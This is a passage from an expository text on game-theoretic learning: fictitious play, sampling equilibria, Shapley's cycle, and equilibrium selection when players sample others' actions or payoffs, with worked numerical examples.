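In a steady state, newcomers who sample the population behave as it already does. A population that starts elsewhere may not reach the steady state, and the steady state may not be a Nash equilibrium. When the Matcher in the matching pennies example gets 2.5 for matching on a, behaviour settles with every Matcher playing a and losing, which is not a Nash equilibrium. In a game that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964, the only resting point is a Nash equilibrium, but players who know the whole record of past play never reach it.

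### Learning from the record

George Brown proposed *fictitious play* in 1951. Two players play the same game repeatedly. Each counts how often the other has taken each action, treats these frequencies as probabilities, and plays a best response to them. According to *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (Aurell and Karreskog, 2020), Brown thought that this would generally lead to a Nash equilibrium. If the process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, but it is not guaranteed to converge.

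Fictitious players read the whole record for free. Gonçalves replaces them with generations of players who pay for each observation. Every period, a new generation samples the record, acts and leaves. Its actions join the record. If rₙ is the distribution of actions in the record after n periods, and b(r) is the behaviour of a generation that samples from r, then

rₙ = [n × rₙ₋₁ + b(rₙ₋₁)]/(n + 1).

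Gonçalves proves that the possible limits of this process are exactly the sequential sampling equilibria. If the record starts at an equilibrium, each generation reproduces it. If the record instead settles at some distribution r, later generations behave more and more like b(r), because b is continuous. The record is the average of all generations, so it also approaches b(r), and therefore r = b(r). The result also holds if recent periods count for more than old ones, or if each generation is finite.

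Gonçalves proves that the record of past play settles in games with two players, two actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, whatever the initial record. In matching pennies, Matchers want to choose the same action as their opponents, and Clashers want to choose the other one. When more Clashers play a, Matchers play it more, which leads Clashers to play it less. The shares therefore circle around the equilibrium, getting closer to it over time. With more actions or more equilibria, Gonçalves cannot rule out endless cycling.

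The proof treats time as continuous, which is a good approximation when each generation adds little to the record. Suppose instead that players sample only the last generation. With a payoff of 1.5 and a cost of 0.05, Clashers play a after seeing a b, and Matchers play b only after seeing two b's. The share p of Matchers playing a then follows the rule

pₜ₊₂ = 1 − pₜ².

The equilibrium share is 0.618. If p starts at 0.60, its values in every second generation are 0.64, 0.59, 0.65 and 0.58, moving further from equilibrium each time. Eventually all Matchers play a for two generations, then all play b for two. If the last generation makes up less than about 89 per cent of the record, a small disturbance dies out.

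### How much of the population changes at once

In the similar process that Salant and Cherry describe for SESI, newcomers who have sampled the previous period's actions replace a fraction ε of the population each period. In the α⁴ game with one observation each, a share 1 − α of newcomers act. If a tenth of the population is new each period,

αₜ = 0.9αₜ₋₁ + 0.1(1 − αₜ₋₁) = 0.1 + 0.8αₜ₋₁.

If 90 per cent of people act at first, the share falls to 82 per cent in the next period, then 75.6, then 70.5. The distance from the equilibrium share, 50 per cent, shrinks by a fifth each period, so after ten periods the share is 54 per cent.

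Salant and Cherry prove that behaviour converges from any starting point if

ε < 1/(1 + f′(1)),

where f′(1) is the slope of the cost when everyone acts. For α⁴ the slope is 4, so less than a fifth of the population may change each period. The condition ensures that the share never overshoots the equilibrium, and it covers every sample size. It is stricter than necessary. With one observation each, the share converges for any ε below 1. If ε is 0.75, it goes from 0.90 to 0.30, 0.60 and 0.45, jumping from side to side as it closes in. If everyone is new each period, it alternates between 0.90 and 0.10 for ever.

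Better information makes overshooting worse. When about 0.72 of people act, as in Nash equilibrium, one more percentage point of actors deters about 1.5 per cent of people who know the exact share. With one observation, it deters only 1 per cent. Here is the largest fraction of the population that can change each period without making the equilibrium unstable:

| What newcomers know about the previous period | Largest fraction |
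|---|---|
| One person's action | 100% |
| Two people's actions | 92% |
| Three people's actions | 89% |
| The exact share | 79% |

If everyone is new each period and knows the exact share who acted in the previous one, a share of 0.90 is followed by 0.34, 0.99 and 0.05, and soon everyone acts in one period and nobody in the next. Few populations turn over that fast, but ε can also be the fraction of people who reconsider each period. Drivers who all check yesterday's traffic each morning would behave this way.

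### Shapley's cycle

Slow change prevents cycles in these examples, but not in Shapley's game. In one version of that game, the row player wants to choose the same action as the column player, while the column player wants to choose the action that comes after the row player's in the order A, B, C, with A following C.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
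| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time. Suppose both are playing A under fictitious play. Once A is Row's most frequent action, Column switches to B. Once B is her most frequent action, Row switches to B too, and then Column moves on to C. Each switch takes more rounds than the last because the record keeps growing. In the long run, a player keeps each new action about 2.1 times as long as the one before, and the share of each action in the record swings between about 13 and 59 per cent. One of the players wins in every round of the cycle, so together they earn 1 per round, compared with 2/3 in equilibrium.

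Small samples can stop this cycle. Suppose there is a large population in each role, and that newcomers gradually replace its members. Each newcomer observes k people in the other role and responds to their most common action, breaking ties at random. If one action's share rises by a percentage point above one third, at the expense of the other two equally, the share of newcomers who respond to it rises by

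- 1 point with one or two observations
- 1.3 points with three
- 1.9 points with six
- 2.02 points with seven.

The equilibrium is stable if this figure is below 2. After a small disturbance, a population therefore returns to the equilibrium if its members see up to six people, but drifts away if they see seven or more.

Noisy choice also makes fictitious play converge in some classes of games, though it does not always prevent cycles. Aurell and Karreskog report that only one family of learning rules has fairly general convergence guarantees. Its players try actions at random until their payoff satisfies them, then keep playing the same action. They can take a very long time to reach equilibrium, and Aurell and Karreskog consider this behavior too unsophisticated for players who know the game.

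### Stability when players sample payoffs

Players who try out their own actions can also end up far from Nash equilibrium, and whether they do can depend on the number of trials. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each cooperate or defect. Both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 1 + g and the other gets −l, where g and l are positive. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

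Sethi showed in 2000 that when each newcomer tries each action once, cooperation dies out if there are any defectors at the start. Cooperating looks better only if the newcomer met a cooperator when he cooperated and a defector when he defected. If a share α of people cooperate, this has probability α(1 − α), which is less than α, so the share falls. It falls slowly, from 50 per cent to 1 per cent only after everyone has reconsidered 98 times on average.

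Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2020) found in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* that more trials can change the outcome. Suppose almost everyone defects, a small share α cooperates, and each newcomer tries each action k times. The probability that he meets one cooperator while cooperating is about kα. His cooperative trials then yield 1 − (k − 1)l in total, where l is the loss from cooperating against a defector, and his defections yield 0. If l is below 1/(k − 1), he cooperates, so about kα of newcomers cooperate and cooperation spreads. If l is above 1/(k − 1), he needs to meet two cooperators, which almost never happens, and cooperation dies out.

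With g = l = 0.3, the results are:

| Trials of each action | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody cooperates |
| 2 | 28% cooperate |
| 3 | 33% cooperate |
| 4 | 36% cooperate |
| 5 or more | A small group of cooperators dies out |

With two to four trials, the population reaches the same state whatever mixture of the two actions it starts from. A newcomer with so few trials can't tell that defecting is better, because his payoffs depend more on whom he happens to meet than on the small gain from defecting. Arigapudi and colleagues cite work by William Sandholm and co-authors on the centipede game, where stable behaviour remains cooperative even with many trials.

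In 29 laboratory sessions of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas that Friederike Mengel reviewed in 2018, 37 per cent of subjects cooperated on average. Cooperation fell as l rose but did not vary with g, as the model predicts for two or three trials. But with that many trials the model also predicts no cooperation when l is above 1, and the median l was 1, so the model cannot explain the cooperation in many of these sessions without assuming some other motive.

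Differences between players can matter too. *Sampling dynamics and stable mixing in hawk-dove games* studies players who sample others' actions in the bargaining game where a buyer and a seller each insist or give way. Suppose each gets 1 if both give way and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player gets 1.1 and the other gets 0.9. Insisting is then better if fewer than 10 per cent of opponents insist. In one convention, all buyers insist and all sellers give way, so no bargain fails.

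Suppose a small share x of sellers begin to insist and a small share y of buyers begin to give way. A new buyer gives way if he sees even one insisting seller in a sample of up to nine. A new seller who sees a buyer give way insists only if she has seen no other buyers.

- If all newcomers see nine people, new sellers don't react to the rare buyer who gives way, so the convention is stable.
- If half of them see one person and half see nine, a share 5x of new buyers give way and a share y/2 of new sellers insist. The two reactions multiply to 2.5, which is more than 1, so the exceptions feed on each other and the convention breaks down.

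The paper proves that under such conditions the population ends up in a state where both actions persist in both roles and bargaining often fails. If everyone instead takes the same number of observations, at least two, the population reaches a convention from almost any starting point.

### Samples that choose between equilibria

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the definition of Nash equilibrium gives no reason to expect one rather than another. Earlier theorists chose between them by assuming that players make rare mistakes and asking where the population spends most of its time in the very long run, but getting there can take extremely long. Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, found that when players respond to small samples of others' actions, the population can settle on one equilibrium quickly,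 even if no one makes mistakes.

Take again the game in which two people earn 2 each by both using technology 1 and 1 each by both using technology 2. If newcomers see two people each, one user of technology 1 is enough to convince them. With a share x of users, newcomers choose it with probability

1 − (1 − x)² = x + x(1 − x),

which is always more than x. If a tenth of the population is new each period, technology 1 goes from 1 per cent to half of the population in just under 50 periods and then takes over. With four observations, a newcomer needs to see two users, and technology 1 spreads only if it starts above about 23 per cent.

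The general condition uses *p-dominance*. An action is p-dominant if it is a best response whenever at least a share p of others take it. If an action is 1/k-dominant and everyone sees k people, anyone who sees at least one person take the action will choose it too, so it spreads from any positive share. The exception is k = 1, which only reproduces the existing shares. Oyama and colleagues allow the number of observations to vary between players and extend the result to actions that become dominant in this sense only after other actions have disappeared.

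*Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* illustrates the extension with a game by Peyton Young. The table gives a player's own payoff:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Plays 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Plays 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

It is an equilibrium for everyone to play the same action, whichever of the three it is. A newcomer who observes two people plays 1 only if both of them played 1. If a share x of people play 1, only a share x² of newcomers do, so the action dies out. Once only actions 2 and 3 are left, seeing one person play 3 makes 3 the better choice. Action 3 then takes over, as long as somebody played it at the start.

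The equilibrium that spreads need not be the best one. Suppose people hunt in pairs. Hunting hare earns 3 whatever the partner does, while hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Someone with two or three observations will choose hare if even one of them is of a hare hunter. So if a population of stag hunters includes a few hare hunters, everyone will end up hunting hare and earning 3 instead of 4.

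### When observations become almost free

In these examples players see a fixed number of people. If they instead decide how many observations to buy, they learn more as the price falls. Gonçalves proves that if the price of an observation falls towards zero and the sequential sampling equilibria approach a limit, that limit is a Nash equilibrium. This holds for any finite game and any priors with full support. In a game with only one Nash equilibrium, such as matching pennies, play must therefore approach it.

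A player's observations are no longer independent once we know that she has stopped, so the result is not a simple case of the law of large numbers, by which the average of many independent observations approaches the truth. The Matcher with a payoff of 1.5 stops at the first a, or after two b's. In equilibrium, 38 per cent of Clashers play a, but the average share of a's in her sample when she stops is 50 per cent, because she stops at once if her first observation is a and samples again if it is b.

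The proof has to show that this bias disappears:

1. If costs are low enough, every player takes at least T observations, unless one of her actions is best whatever the others do. T can be as large as we like, and the first T observations are independent.
2. After many observations, her beliefs are close to the shares in her sample, whatever the sample contains.
3. Those shares must also be close to the truth when she stops, which may be long after the first T observations.

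For the last step, Gonçalves claims that the average distance between the sample shares and the true ones cannot rise if a player continues sampling after T observations. This is not true in general. When half of Matchers play a, the Clasher who takes a third observation only if the first two differ is off by 0.25 on average after two observations and by 0.33 when he stops. The theorem is still correct, because long samples hardly ever stray. For an opponent with two actions, the probability that the sample share is ever more than δ from the truth after T observations is at most

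2e^(−2δ²T)/(1 − e^(−2δ²)).

For an error of five percentage points and T = 2,000, this bound is less than 2 per cent. It covers all later moments at once, so it holds no matter which of them the player chooses to stop at.

### Which equilibria players can reach

Gonçalves calls a Nash equilibrium *reachable* if it is the limit of some sequence of sampling equilibria. Not every Nash equilibrium is reachable, and Gonçalves proves two results about those that are.

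An equilibrium is not reachable if anyone in it takes a weakly dominated action. In the earlier game, "top" and "bottom" both yield 0 against top, while against bottom, top yields 2 and bottom yields 1. One Nash equilibrium has one player choosing top and the other bottom. But a player whose prior has full support always gives some weight to opponents who choose bottom, so top looks strictly better to her and she never chooses bottom. For the same reason, sampling voters would never all vote for the candidate they like least.

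Learning from samples can reach every equilibrium in which each player takes a single, undominated action, but perhaps only with suitable priors. Suppose a player's opponent always plays L, though he could also play C or R. Her actions T and B do equally well against L, but T does better than B against C and worse against R. No matter how many L's she sees, she still gives C and R a small probability. If her prior makes C more likely than R, she can keep choosing T forever, and if it makes R more likely, she can keep choosing B.

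However, an equilibrium is reachable from any full-support priors if each player's action remains a best response when the others' behaviour changes slightly. In the technology game, the equilibrium where everyone uses technology 1 and the one where everyone uses technology 2 both meet this condition. Low information costs therefore do not determine which one players reach, although a fixed sample of two does. Gonçalves's two results do not establish which mixed equilibria are reachable in games with several equilibria.

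### Why cheap information may not be enough

The theorem assumes that players plan ahead. Short-sighted players buy an observation only if that observation alone is worth its cost. With a uniform prior, the shopper from the first section chooses to compare prices, and seeing a single price can't change that choice. If she is short-sighted, she never samples a price, however little sampling costs. Sellers find that all shoppers compare, so they all charge the low price. Every shopper would then gain by buying at once, but none finds this out. Gonçalves notes that, for this reason, short-sighted sampling generally fails to reach Nash equilibrium.

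Players also need records that distinguish the actions that matter. If the records combine those actions, as the auction records do with dealers' and collectors' bids, play approaches an analogy-based expectation equilibrium.

Priors that exclude the truth can prevent an equilibrium from existing, as an earlier example showed, or lead play to the wrong place. Suppose Matchers with a payoff of 1.5 are certain that either 20 or 50 per cent of Clashers play a. Each a they see multiplies the odds in favour of 50 per cent by 2.5, and each b multiplies them by 0.625. The evidence is balanced if the true share q satisfies

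q ln 2.5 = (1 − q) ln 1.6,

which gives q ≈ 0.34. If q is higher and observations are almost free, nearly all Matchers conclude that it is 50 per cent and play a, which drives Clashers to b. If it is lower, the reverse happens. Play therefore settles at 0.34 instead of the Nash share of 0.40, and Matchers who play a earn 0.51 on average while those who play b earn 0.66. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's *Berk–Nash equilibrium* generalizes this case: players respond to whichever of the possibilities they consider best fits the data.

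Even players with good priors make errors when the environment changes, because old data describe conditions that no longer hold. In the α⁴ game, if a tenth of people are new each period and changes in costs raise the equilibrium share by one percentage point per period, the actual share follows five points behind. If newcomers sample from a record in which all periods count equally, the gap keeps growing for as long as the change lasts.

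Giving recent periods more weight shortens the lag, but it also limits what anyone can learn. In Aurell and Karreskog's model, two people drawn from large populations play each period, as when two bidders compete for a house, and nobody plays twice. The probability of sampling a past game is multiplied by β with each later game. If β = 0.9, the whole record is about as informative as 19 equally weighted observations, so even players who drew unlimited samples from it would not know the true shares.

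Behaviour in this model keeps changing, but the changes have a stable long-run pattern. As mistakes become rare, play concentrates on the smallest sets of actions that contain every best response to play within them. Aurell and Karreskog show that in nearly all games where these sets include at most two actions per player, play stays close to Nash equilibria, or to points near them if samples are small.

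### Reading the same data differently

Players may also interpret data differently. Salant and Cherry prove that if players draw independent samples but use different unbiased inference procedures, there is still only one SESI, and with a convex cost, fewer people act than in Nash equilibrium. They contrast their model with work by Annie Liang (2018), who asked whether players with different statistical rules converge to Nash equilibrium when they all see the same long sequence of data about what determines their payoffs.

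In the first section, one shopper takes her sample at face value and the other starts from a uniform prior. The difference between them shrinks as data accumulate. When the true share of high prices is 1/4, they make different choices 40 per cent of the time after seeing five prices. After 100 prices, they can differ only if exactly 25 are high, which happens 9 per cent of the time. As long as their choices can differ, a seller who has seen the same prices can't predict what shoppers will do unless he knows which rule they use.

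Sharing the data can also keep behaviour from settling, even if everyone uses the same rule. With independent samples, the errors of a large population cancel out, so its behaviour can settle exactly. Suppose instead that in the α⁴ game all newcomers in a period see the same person, so they either all act or all stay out. If a tenth of people are new each period, the share who act still averages 0.5 in the long run, but its standard deviation remains about eight percentage points.
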